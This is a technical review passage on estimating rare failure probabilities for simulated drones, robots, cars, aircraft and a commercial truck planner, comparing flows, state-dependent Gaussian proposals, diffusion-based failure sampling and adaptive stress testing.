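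In Lipkis and Agogino's test with a known answer, random disturbances push a drone up or down at each of five time steps, and the drone fails if it sinks more than 15 metres. The true failure probability is $9.9 \times 10^{-12}$. After about 10 million simulations, they estimated it as $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$, with a standard error equivalent to a factor of 1.8. They did not test neural bridge sampling, but according to its formula for the number of simulations, it would reach such a probability in about 21 stages and 211,000 simulations with a thousand samples.

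## Learned proposals against simpler ones on simulated robots and aircraft

Two studies from Stanford University compare their methods with the cross-entropy method, which the tests of neural bridge sampling left out. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues use the coordinates of a trained normalizing flow, and Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer use a Gaussian that depends on the system's current state.

### Fitting the proposal in a flow's coordinates

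For Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, $x$ is the outcome of a simulation, such as the position and heading of a robot, instead of the disturbances that led to it. No formula exists for the density of these outcomes, so the flow has to learn it from data. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the simulator many times under nominal conditions and train a flow $x = T(u)$ on the outcomes, where $u$ is standard Gaussian noise.
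2. For each failure mode, choose points that represent it. They can be failing outcomes from the training runs, or the corners of a box that the user draws around unsafe states.
3. Map the points into the space of $u$, called the latent space, and find the smallest ellipsoid that contains them.
4. Fit a Gaussian or Gaussian mixture to the ellipsoids with an existing method, using the distance to the nearest ellipsoid as the performance function.
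5. Draw samples from the fitted proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

To find the ellipsoid, a standard solver looks for a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that minimize $\log\det A^{-1}$, which grows with the volume, while keeping $\|Au_i + b\| \le 1$ for every chosen point $u_i$. The performance function for one ellipsoid is then

$$f(u) = \|Au + b\| - 1,$$

which is negative inside the ellipsoid and rises smoothly outside it. It is quick to compute, whereas checking whether a point lies in an arbitrary region can be slow. The contours of a Gaussian are also ellipsoids, so the proposal can match the region well.

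The estimate in the last step is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{f(u_i) \le 0\}\,\frac{\varphi(u_i)}{q(u_i)},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density of the noise. Its expected value is the Gaussian probability of the ellipsoid, which is also the probability that the flow produces an outcome in the corresponding region. Neither the simulator nor the true distribution of outcomes appears in the formula, so the weights can't correct an inaccurate flow or an ellipsoid of the wrong shape.

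The weights could correct the flow if it modelled disturbances with a known nominal density $p$. The correct weight would then be $p(T(u))\,|\det J_T(u)|/q(u)$, and the engineer would run the simulator on each $T(u)$ to see whether the system fails. Helal and Elvira weight their samples by the known input density in this way.

### The robot, the racing car and the F-16

The robot drives for 40 seconds with noisy dynamics. At 15 seconds it may randomly reverse its direction of turn, so its outcomes form two branches. Failure means ending in one of two boxes, defined by position and heading. The racing car drifts around a corner, and its failures have either a large yaw angle or a low yaw rate. The F-16 starts its dive from a random state, and failure means a high pitch or a low altitude. The outcomes have 3 variables for the robot, 8 for the car and 12 for the F-16.

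Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues fitted proposals with the cross-entropy method and with sequential importance sampling, which moves samples towards failure by resampling and Markov chain steps. They ran each method in both the latent and the original space, 100 times for the robot and the car and 20 times for the F-16. The table gives the average relative error, its spread and three measures of sample quality. A high density score means the samples lie where true failures are closely packed, and a low negative log-density means they are plausible under the flow.

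| System | Method and space | Relative error | Coverage | Density score | Negative log-density | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, $P = 0.0072$ | Cross-entropy, latent | +48.0% ± 7.5% | 0.791 | 0.984 | 3.4 | 4,560 |
| | Sequential, latent | +47.9% ± 11.8% | 0.707 | 0.990 | 3.1 | 9,330 |
| | Cross-entropy, original | −53.9% ± 27.2% | 0.378 | 0.972 | 3.4 | 11,040 |
| | Sequential, original | +5.8% ± 14.7% | 0.565 | 0.584 | 8.0 | 12,030 |
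| Racing car, $P = 0.0062$ | Cross-entropy, latent | −4.0% ± 1.1% | 0.813 | 1.058 | 8.4 | 29,900 |
| | Sequential, latent | −3.6% ± 3.2% | 0.791 | 1.080 | 8.7 | 61,200 |
| | Cross-entropy, original | −1.0% ± 66.1% | 0.555 | 1.009 | 12.3 | 34,200 |
| | Sequential, original | +6.0% ± 28.0% | 0.706 | 0.886 | 12.8 | 63,150 |
| F-16, $P = 0.0043$ | Cross-entropy, latent | −61.5% ± 0.1% | 0.586 | 0.668 | −32.5 | 300,000 |
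| | Sequential, latent | −61.4% ± 0.3% | 0.575 | 0.669 | −32.1 | 622,500 |
| | Cross-entropy, original | −100.0% ± 0.0% | 0.023 | 0.121 | 22.9 | 895,000 |
| | Sequential, original | −99.9% ± 0.3% | 0.095 | 0.028 | 37.3 | 652,500 |

The latent space makes the search easier. On the racing car, the cross-entropy method in the original space gives the right estimate on average, but a single run is typically off by 66%, compared with 4% in the latent space. On the F-16, the methods in the original space miss almost all of the failure probability.

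The latent estimates can be very precise and still wrong. The two methods search differently, yet their errors on each system are almost identical, at about +48%, −4% and −61%. The likely explanation is that both measured the flow's probability of the ellipsoids correctly, but that this differs from the true probability of failure. For the robot, part of the error may come from the ellipsoids, which have to be larger than the boxes they enclose. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues accept such an overestimate because it is conservative. But the F-16 estimate is less than half the true value, so it understates the risk. In that case, either the flow puts too little probability near failure, or the ellipsoids, built from a small subset of the training data, leave out some failures.

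The last column of the table also understates the computation required, because it counts only evaluations of the ellipsoid formula, which need no simulation. Training the flow had already taken 100,000 simulations for the robot, 500,000 for the car and a million for the F-16. At these failure probabilities, the training simulations would contain about 720, 3,100 and 4,300 failures. Estimating the probabilities by counting those failures would give relative errors of 3.7%, 1.8% and 1.5%, lower than the latent method's on all three systems.

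An engineer who changes the definition of failure can recount the stored outcomes under the new one. The same flow also still works, which is one argument for the method, but it would help only with events too rare to appear in the training runs, where its density is an extrapolation.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) show how far such extrapolations can differ in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*. They took 2,916 cases of a car cutting in on a motorway from drone recordings and described each by three speeds and a distance. They fitted the nominal distribution once with a flow and once with a kernel density estimate. They then estimated how often a standard driver model would crash, using 10,000 plain runs to build a proposal and 10,000 weighted runs for the estimate.

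The estimated collision probability was about 40 times higher with the kernel estimate than with the flow. The flow fitted held-out cut-ins better overall, but it was no better at the extremes, where the crashes happen, and was worse there when data were scarce. The true probability is unknown, so the study can't show which estimate is closer. De Gelder and colleagues used a kernel estimate as the proposal in both cases because its wide tails make it less likely to miss crashes.

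### A Gaussian that depends on the state

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer avoid the problem of an unknown outcome density by sampling the disturbances, whose nominal distribution they know. Let $s_t$ be the state of the simulated system at step $t$ and $x_t$ the disturbance. The density of a whole run under nominal conditions is

$$p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t)\; r(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, x_t),$$

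where $r$ stands for everything the simulator does with the disturbance, including the sensor reading and the controller's response. The proposal replaces $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ with $q(x_t \mid s_t)$ and changes nothing else. In the ratio of the two densities, the initial state and all the factors $r$ cancel, which leaves

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The engineer can treat the simulator as a black box, and the importance weights correct for any error in the networks as long as $q$ can produce every failure.

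There is a good theoretical reason to let the proposal depend on the state. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give the ideal proposal for one step as

$$q^*(x \mid s) = p(x \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,x)}{V(s)},$$

where $V(s)$ is the probability of eventually failing from state $s$, and $Q(s,x)$ is that probability after disturbance $x$. Suppose that the state and the disturbance together determine the next state. Then $Q(s_t,x_t) = V(s_{t+1})$, and each step contributes a factor $V(s_t)/V(s_{t+1})$ to the weight. The intermediate terms cancel, and a run that ends in failure has weight $V(s_1)$. All failing runs from the same starting state then have the same weight. In general, a distribution that ignores the state can't achieve this, because the disturbance that brings a failure closer depends on what the system is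 doing.

At each step, the Stanford proposal approximates $q^*(x \mid s)$ with a Gaussian whose mean and covariance come from small networks with two hidden layers. This simple density can still produce several failure modes. In one test, a controller tries to keep a pendulum upright, and it can fall either way. If the network pushes left whenever the pendulum leans left, and right whenever it leans right, the first few random pushes decide which way it falls. A flow over the whole sequence of pushes would have to stretch space steeply to separate the sequences that end in left falls from those that end in right falls, but here the pendulum's motion separates them.

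The approximation is limited when a hard push in either direction from the same state would cause a failure, because one Gaussian has to cover both pushes and everything between them. The proposal also draws the starting state from its nominal distribution, so it doesn't help find failures that need an unusual starting state.

### The Metropolis–Hastings training loop

The training loop keeps a set of stored runs and gradually replaces them with runs that better represent the failure distribution. In each round it simulates an equal number of new runs with the current networks and pairs each one with a stored run. The new run replaces the stored run with probability

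$$\min\left(1, \frac{\tilde w_{\text{new}}}{\tilde w_{\text{stored}}}\right), \qquad \tilde w = \frac{w}{1 + e^{(f-\gamma)/\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 0.01.$$

This is the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule with a smooth curve in place of the sharp failure boundary. A run that misses the threshold by 0.05 always replaces one with the same $w$ that misses it by 0.10. The reverse replacement has a 0.7% probability.

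After the replacements, a gradient step raises the density that the networks give to the disturbances in the stored runs. This approximately minimizes the forward KL divergence and needs no derivatives of the simulator. A round without failures does little harm, because the best runs from earlier rounds stay in the set. In the algorithm as printed, each stored run keeps its original weight although the networks have since changed, so the update is only approximately correct. This affects the training but not the final estimate.

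The final estimate averages the weighted failures over all simulated runs, including those from training. The method weights each run using the proposal that produced it, so the run's expected contribution is $P$ whatever happened in earlier rounds, and the average is unbiased. Training therefore needs no extra simulations, although early runs are less informative than late ones.

### Four systems with equal budgets

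Besides the pendulum, the tests cover three larger systems. In the first, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the disturbances change how the pedestrian moves and where the car perceives the pedestrian to be. In the second, an aircraft collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the disturbances change the vertical speed of an intruding aircraft. In the third, the F-16 starts in a banked dive 578 feet above the ground, and the input again consists of 1,200 sensor errors.

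Each method had 50,000 simulations per trial and ten trials per system. The cross-entropy method fitted a state-independent distribution for the disturbance at each step. Another baseline, PG-AIS, trained its proposal by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average relative error, with the average absolute error in brackets.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | State-dependent Gaussian |
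|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | $1.96 \times 10^{-5}$ | −39% (81%) | −54% (53%) | −41% (47%) | −4% (6%) |
| Crosswalk | 100 | $5.90 \times 10^{-5}$ | +15% (28%) | −22% (22%) | −26% (41%) | −2% (9%) |
| Collision avoidance | 40 | $2.23 \times 10^{-5}$ | +30% (54%) | −18% (26%) | −91% (91%) | −5% (18%) |
| F-16 | 200 | $6.59 \times 10^{-5}$ | +39% (74%) | +63% (113%) | −91% (94%) | +6% (9%) |

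The reference values come from ten million plain runs per system. These runs produced between about 200 and 660 failures per system, so the reference values have relative errors of 4 to 7%. The average errors of the state-dependent proposal are therefore too small to distinguish from zero.

The absolute error of Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer's method is 13 times smaller than that of the cross-entropy method on the F-16 and 9 times smaller on the pendulum. The factor is only 2.4 at the crosswalk and 1.4 for collision avoidance, where ten trials are too few to be sure of any difference. They conclude that their method has at most half the variance of the baselines, but the collision-avoidance result against cross-entropy doesn't support this.

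The pendulum result shows that a simple proposal can fail without warning. The cross-entropy proposal pushed in only one direction and found only one of the two failure modes. Its estimates were about half the true value, with a spread of only 5 percentage points between trials, as the theory predicts for a proposal that misses half the failure probability. A mixture of two Gaussians over the 20 pushes could have covered both directions, but the study didn't include one, so the measured gain is over a weak form of the cross-entropy method.

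### Where the gains come from

Neither study tests whether a more expressive density alone helps. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues fit simple proposals in both spaces and change only the coordinates. Their largest gain over cross-entropy was on the racing car, where the typical error was 16 times smaller, but this required half a million extra simulations. On the robot, the latent version of cross-entropy was only slightly better, with a typical error of 49% compared with 60%.

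Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer obtain their gains at equal budgets with a very simple Gaussian density at each step. Conditioning on the state is the most obvious source of the improvement, but it isn't enough, because PG-AIS also uses a learned policy to choose disturbances and did worse than cross-entropy on three of the four systems. The training loop probably matters as well. The study did not train the state-dependent Gaussian with ordinary weighted cross-entropy updates, which could separate the two effects.

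A better choice of Gaussian mixture can also bring a large gain. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer ran the cross-entropy method with full covariance matrices and with their low-rank matrices. They tested both versions on a formula with 40 or 60 inputs and a vibrating oscillator with 100 or 200. The full-matrix version underestimated the failure probability by more than 99% in all four cases. The low-rank version had an average error of at most 2.4% in each case and used fewer evaluations (30,000 against about 38,000). An engineer who compared a flow only with the full-matrix version would credit the neural network with a gain that changing the covariance matrix can also achieve.

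The low-rank mixture did much worse on the F-16 with 202 inputs. After 69,000 simulations, its average error was −49%, with a spread of 62 percentage points. Plain Monte Carlo would have produced about 42 failures in that many runs, for a relative error of 15%. The same test is a reason to distrust coverage as a measure of quality, because the full-covariance mixture had higher coverage than the low-rank one (0.65 against 0.52) even though it produced only stalls and missed the ground collisions.

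These are three different F-16 problems, so their errors can't be used to rank the methods. But the state-dependent proposal had the smallest error, and it was tested on the version with the rarest failures and the longest input, 1,200 numbers. Its networks generate six numbers at a time and the simulator connects each step to the next, so it never has to fit a distribution to all 1,200 at once.

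### Driving software and language models

The product of per-step ratios also works for complete driving software, with a proposal that uses no neural density. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe on a simulated copy of a test track in Michigan. From about 3,500 laps they estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile, about a thousand times the rate for human drivers. At that rate, plain simulation would take about 33,000 miles to produce a hundred crashes. They gave the software the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out perception errors.

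In *Part I* of the same work (2026), Liu and colleagues build the proposal by finding, at each step, the background vehicle most likely to cause a crash and making its dangerous manoeuvres more probable. All the other vehicles drive normally, so their ratios are exactly one, which keeps the weights from degenerating. To judge which manoeuvres are dangerous, they use a model of human driving as a stand-in for the tested software. Yang, Bai and colleagues warn that if the stand-in handles a situation safely and the real software does not, the proposal will rarely sample that situation and may underestimate the crash rate. They recommend combining several stand-ins.

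Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply a sequential neural proposal to language models, whose own random outputs can cause the rare event. A language model generates text one token at a time, so the importance weight is again a product of ratios, one per token. They build the proposal by changing the model's parameters to make the event more common, with a penalty that keeps the estimate stable. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$ and an independent reference probability for each.

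## Diffusion models that generate failures of simulated aircraft, cars and trucks

A proposal can generate a whole sequence of disturbances at once instead of choosing them one at a time. Delecki and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate all 1,200 sensor errors of an F-16 flight together, a method they call diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). Two later studies applied versions of DiFS to a car at an intersection and to the planning software of a commercial truck.

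### How DiFS trains its model

Training needs no recorded failures, because it starts from the nominal distribution and works towards failure in rounds:

1. Draw 10,000 disturbance sequences from the nominal distribution, simulate each one, and store it with its performance value.
2. Set a temporary threshold at a quantile of the latest batch's performance values. Delecki and colleagues used the median for most problems and the 30% quantile for the F-16.
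3. Train the diffusion model on the stored sequences below this threshold, with the performance value as an extra input.
4. Generate 10,000 new sequences, requesting performance values below the threshold. Simulate them and store them with the values they actually produced.
5. Return to step 2 until the threshold reaches failure or the simulations run out.

The budget was 50,000 simulations for the two easier problems and 100,000 for the others. Giving the model the performance value as an extra input speeds up training. On the two-corner example, training converged in about four rounds with this input and eight without it.

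The procedure resembles the cross-entropy method with a neural network in place of the Gaussian, but it trains on the selected samples without importance weights. This is harmless in the first round, since all samples come from $p$. In later rounds the model trains on its own output, and if it has begun to generate too few samples of a failure mode, there are no weights to correct the imbalance.

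### What failure rate, density and coverage measure

Delecki and colleagues judge a trained model by its failure rate, density and coverage. The failure rate is the share of the model's samples that fail. Density and coverage come from work on image generators by Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. Both require a reference set of true failures, which Delecki and colleagues collected by plain Monte Carlo sampling.

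Draw a ball around each of the $N$ reference failures, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference failures. With $M$ generated samples,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \#\{\text{balls that contain sample } j\}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\text{balls that contain at least one sample}\}.$$

Density has no upper limit. Naeem and colleagues prove that a perfect sampler has an expected density of 1, so a value well above 1 means that the samples are too concentrated. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows.

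Coverage lies between 0 and 1, but even a perfect sampler misses some balls by chance. With $k = 5$ and 1,000 points in each of the two sets, as in the DiFS tests, the formula of Naeem and colleagues gives an expected coverage of 0.969 for a perfect sampler.

Coverage changes little when the generator produces failure modes in the wrong proportions. Suppose it produces some mode $r$ times as often as it should. Near a reference failure in that mode, each neighbour is a true failure with probability $1/(1+r)$ and a generated sample otherwise. The ball contains no generated samples if the five nearest neighbours are all true failures, so coverage within the mode is about $1-(1+r)^{-5}$. For a mode that appears half as often as it should, coverage is still about 87%.

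Losing a rare mode hardly affects coverage. If a mode holds 1% of the failure probability, only about ten of the 1,000 reference failures belong to it, so losing it lowers coverage by 0.01. The loss is serious for a weighted estimate. If only one sample in a million lands in that mode, $\chi^2$ is at least 99 by the lower bound in the theory section.

Failure rate, by contrast, is directly related to importance sampling. If the set $B$ in the same bound is the whole failure region, then $1+\chi^2 \ge 1/R$ for a sampler with failure rate $R$. A low failure rate therefore limits how much any weighting could gain, but a high failure rate doesn't guarantee a gain.

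### Five problems and two competitors

The tests compare DiFS with a cross-entropy method that fits two Gaussians and with adaptive stress testing, which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the disturbance at each step. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a reward that depends on how likely the disturbances are and on whether a failure occurs, so the agent looks for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several categories of near mid-air collision when applied to a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

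An agent meant to find the most likely failure produces samples that poorly represent failures in general, so one should expect low coverage from this method. With Gaussian sensor errors, the most likely failure has almost no noise in the directions that do not affect whether the system fails, whereas a typical failure has ordinary noise in all directions.

All three methods used the same number of simulations and five random seeds per problem. Run times are in hours on a machine with one GPU.

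| Problem | Inputs | Failure probability | DiFS | Cross-entropy | Stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 2 | $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Pendulum | 100 | $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2.93 | 0.22 | 2.58 |
| Intersection | 96 | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 20.19 | 3.48 | 26.83 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 7.24 | 0.74 | 9.22 |
| F-16 | 1,200 | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 7.59 | 0.66 | 12.85 |

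For the two corners, the table gives the exact probability instead of the $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ that Delecki and colleagues print. Their figure of ten million reference runs also looks wrong. That many runs would produce about 36 failures at the exact probability and 350 at the printed one, but the reference set has 1,000. At the exact probability, 1,000 failures would take about 280 million runs. The comparison between the methods is unaffected, because all three are measured against the same reference set.

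DiFS had the highest density and coverage on every problem. On the two with the longest inputs, the averages and their spreads over the five seeds were:

| Problem | Method | Density | Coverage | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 0.653 ± 0.065 | 0.876 ± 0.043 | 0.667 ± 0.071 |
| | Cross-entropy | no failures | no failures | 0 |
| | Stress testing | 0.113 ± 0.082 | 0.031 ± 0.016 | 0.912 ± 0.065 |
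| F-16 | DiFS | 0.886 ± 0.031 | 0.981 ± 0.005 | 0.687 ± 0.035 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.742 ± 0.361 | 0.341 ± 0.359 | 0.424 ± 0.411 |
| | Stress testing | 0.156 ± 0.302 | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 0.410 ± 0.489 |

The lander results show why an engineer should not choose a method by failure rate alone. Stress testing made the lander miss its pad 91% of the time, but the samples it generated came near only 3% of the reference failures. Samples from DiFS produced failures less often but covered 88% of the reference failures.

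On the F-16, the competing methods performed inconsistently. The stress-testing agents had a failure rate of 0.410 with a spread of 0.489, which would result if two of the five agents almost always caused a crash and three almost never did. The cross-entropy results also varied widely between seeds. A full covariance matrix for 1,200 inputs has 720,600 distinct entries, and the comparison does not include a low-rank mixture like the one that worked on the vibrating oscillator with 200 inputs.

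The F-16 coverage of 0.981 is as high as the expected coverage of a perfect sampler. But Delecki and colleagues looked for separate clusters in the disturbances and found them only for the pendulum and the lander. The F-16 result therefore shows that the model can represent long sequences, but gives little evidence on whether it finds several failure modes.

The two corners test that more directly, and coverage there was 0.839. A sampler that was exact within each corner but sent 87% of its samples to one and 13% to the other would get the same score. Importance weights could easily correct such an imbalance. Without them, an engineer who used the sample to judge how the system fails would think one failure was about seven times as common as the other.

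Delecki and colleagues compute the density and coverage metrics from the simulated vehicles' paths, not from the disturbances. Many noise sequences lead to nearly the same flight, because the aircraft's motion averages out much of the noise. A model can therefore reproduce the flights well but assign the wrong probability density to the noise sequences, and the importance weights depend on that density.

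Whether DiFS saves time depends on how rare the failures are. The reference runs for the F-16 took about 0.04 seconds each on one processor core. In the 7.6 hours that DiFS needed, that core could have run 670,000 plain simulations and found about 74 failures, enough to estimate the failure probability to within about 12%. On the lander, 7.2 hours of plain simulation would probably have found one failure or none. The cross-entropy method used as many simulations on the F-16 as DiFS did and finished in 40 minutes, so DiFS spent most of its F-16 time on the network.

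### A car at a four-way intersection

DiFS as first published assumes that every simulation starts from the same state. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, removed this restriction by also giving the model the starting positions and speeds. In their simulations, a car enters a junction from the south and a second vehicle arrives from one of four directions. At each of 23 time steps, the car measures the other vehicle's relative position and velocity with Gaussian errors, so each simulation has 92 random inputs. A simulation counts as a failure if the vehicles collide.

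They trained a separate model for each direction and kept the best 10% of samples in each round. They compared the diffusion model with a cross-entropy method that used a single Gaussian, a weaker baseline than the two Gaussians in the DiFS tests. As a reference, they ran plain Monte Carlo on a computer cluster for three weeks, including 707 million simulations with the second vehicle coming from the south. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the diffusion model's result first, then the cross-entropy method's.

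| Second vehicle from | Failure probability | Failure rate | Density | Coverage | Diffusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 21.34% / 0% | 0.90 / none | 0.80 / none | 16 hours |
| North | $7.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.48% / 1.30% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 | 90 hours |
| West | $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.94% / 0.69% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 | 31 hours |
| East | $9.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.60% / 1.38% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 | 33 hours |

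The diffusion model's clearest success is in the south scenario, where collisions are rarest. More than a fifth of its samples caused a collision, while the cross-entropy method found none. The diffusion model did miss a few collisions that involved unusual sideways motion.

In the other three scenarios, the model covered more failures than the cross-entropy method, but at least 98% of its samples were harmless. In the north scenario, the cross-entropy method's samples led to failure nearly three times as often as the model's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which a sampler that concentrates on a few reliable ways to crash can produce failures more often than one that covers many. That fits the north scenario, where the cross-entropy method had about half the model's coverage.

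The trade-off doesn't explain why the diffusion model's own failure rate was only six times the nominal rate after 90 hours of training. The bound above implies that even perfect weights could reduce the number of simulations by at most a factor of about 6. In the south scenario, the same bound allows a factor of more than 100,000.

Part of the cause may be that the model controls only the sensor errors. The starting state, the other vehicle's driving style and the car's destination all come from their nominal distributions. If the vehicles start far enough apart, no plausible sensor error makes them collide. The ideal proposal would sample dangerous starting states more often, which this model cannot do.

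Wang and colleagues conclude that their samples have high density and coverage in every scenario, but the coverage of 0.43 in the west scenario means that most of the reference failures there had no generated sample nearby. They trained only one model per scenario, so it's unclear how much the numbers would change if they repeated the training.

### The planner of a commercial truck

These tests use simple driving policies from academic research. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) instead applies DiFS and adaptive stress testing to the planner of an autonomous truck built by Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position.

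The noise is artificial. At each step it is Gaussian with mean zero, and its standard deviations in metres are

$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the distances to the car along and across the road. At 50 metres, the position along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. Warner and colleagues chose this model as an upper limit on what a perception system may get wrong, which avoids measuring a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

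This argument holds for the size of the errors but not for their timing. The study calculates the probability of a noise sequence by summing log-probabilities over the steps, which treats successive errors as independent. Under that assumption, the probability that twenty errors in a row are all more than one standard deviation to the left is about $10^{-16}$. A real tracker that has locked onto the wrong part of a vehicle could easily produce such a sequence. Warner and colleagues found that a leftward bias is necessary for a collision in this scenario, so assuming independence may make the dangerous pattern look far rarer than it is.

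Plain Monte Carlo found no collisions in 2,000 runs of the planner, which took 26 hours. If the probability of a collision in each run is $P$, the chance of no collisions in 2,000 runs is $(1-P)^{2000}$, which drops to 5% at $P = 0.0015$. So with 95% confidence, the planner collides in fewer than about one in 670 such runs. This bound applies to one traffic situation under one noise model, and the true probability could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. In the same Monte Carlo comparison, a simple academic driver model collided in 40.1% of runs.

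Stress testing and DiFS each trained on 1,000 simulations, then ran 300 more. Stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of those 300 and DiFS in 3.1% (nine collisions). At cloud prices, each collision cost about 2 cents with stress testing and 52 cents with DiFS. Stress testing also benefited from a search over its settings, which took 4,500 simulations (15 configurations of 300 each).

DiFS began with 500 nominal runs, kept the 30% that came closest to a collision, and trained on those 150. It then generated 500 more and trained again. Its original tests used 50 to 100 times as many simulations, so the 3.1% is weak evidence of what it could achieve on this planner with more data.

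DiFS also found far more likely failures than stress testing did, although the stress-testing agent was meant to find the most likely failure. The average log-probability of the noise was −1,491 for DiFS and −2,870 for stress testing. Both sums stop at the collision, so runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable, but a gap of 1,380 in a natural logarithm is very large. Warner and colleagues noticed that the stress-testing agent also pushed the noise to the right before a collision for no useful reason, and that its failures tended to follow a single pattern.

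Some of DiFS's advantage may reflect noise that had barely changed from nominal. In the search over settings, two stress-testing agents that learned badly caused collisions in only 3% of runs, and their average log-probabilities were −1,186 and −1,885, one on each side of the DiFS value. An agent can cause more collisions by adding more extreme noise, so a fair comparison would match the failure rates and compare the likelihoods, or match the likelihoods and compare the failure rates.

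Warner and colleagues also asked whether the truck could have avoided the nine DiFS collisions. They count a collision as unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², the truck's limit. By this rule, four were unavoidable and five were failures of the planner. But the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so a truck that had braked earlier might have avoided some of the four. The planner was also working from false positions, and the rule doesn't distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad data.

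### From generated failures to a failure probability

None of the three studies computes an importance weight from its trained model or uses the model to estimate a failure probability, although the truck study describes these methods as importance sampling in its title and text. The only probabilities the studies report come from plain Monte Carlo.

For these problems, a usable weight is easier to obtain than the general difficulty with diffusion densities suggests. The nominal noise in all of them is Gaussian, so after rescaling it is a standard Gaussian vector. Adding noise by the usual diffusion step leaves such a vector standard Gaussian, and the exact reverse step is therefore known without any training:

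$$x_{k-1} = \sqrt{1-\beta_k}\;x_k + \sqrt{\beta_k}\;\varepsilon_k.$$

The trained model instead computes $x_{k-1} = \mu_k + \sqrt{\beta_k}\,\varepsilon_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the output of the network. Both steps are Gaussian with the same variance and differ only in their centres. Let $\delta_k = (\mu_k - \sqrt{1-\beta_k}\,x_k)/\sqrt{\beta_k}$ be the difference between the centres in standard deviations. The ratio of the two densities, multiplied over all the steps, is the path weight described in the theory section:

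$$\log w = -\sum_{k}\Big(\tfrac12\|\delta_k\|^2 + \delta_k\cdot\varepsilon_k\Big).$$

The sampler already computes every term in the weights, so they need no extra network evaluations. The weights give an unbiased estimate of $P$ when applied to fresh samples from the finished model, provided the sampler also adds noise in its last step.

The weights would also show how good the model is as a proposal. On the F-16, a nearly perfect model would give every failing sample a log-weight near $\log(1.1 \times 10^{-4}) = -9.1$. If the log-weights of the failing samples were roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate would be efficient. With a standard deviation of 3, about 8,000 failures would provide as much information as one from the ideal proposal. Coverage does not measure this difference. As before, the log-weights would not reveal a failure mode that the model never samples.

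*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of this form when the nominal distribution is itself a diffusion model, such as a fast substitute for a climate simulator. The method steers samples towards an extreme event during denoising and updates their weights at every step. When a few samples dominate, it duplicates those and discards the rest. The estimate is unbiased even if the steering is poor, though poor steering increases its variance. On a climate model, for events with probabilities from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, the method needed between 9 and 1,413 times less computation than plain Monte Carlo. It estimates the probability under the diffusion model, so any error in that model remains in the estimate. This error would not arise if the nominal distribution were known Gaussian sensor noise.

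Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, also describe their guided diffusion model as exact importance sampling. They aim to find failures quickly, and they point out that the model need not represent the tested system faithfully, because the simulator checks every candidate. That argument is sound for search, but estimating a failure probability would require weights that correct for the difference between the learned model and the nominal distribution. Khandait and colleagues also warn that stronger guidance can magnify the model's errors.

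Weights are even simpler in stress testing when the agent samples each disturbance from an explicit distribution, as in the truck study. The weight is then a product of ratios, one per time step, as it is for the state-dependent Gaussian. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino suggest building a proposal distribution around a learned failure policy and weighting each failure by $p/q$. But if the agent has settled on one pattern of failure, the estimate will almost always leave out the others.

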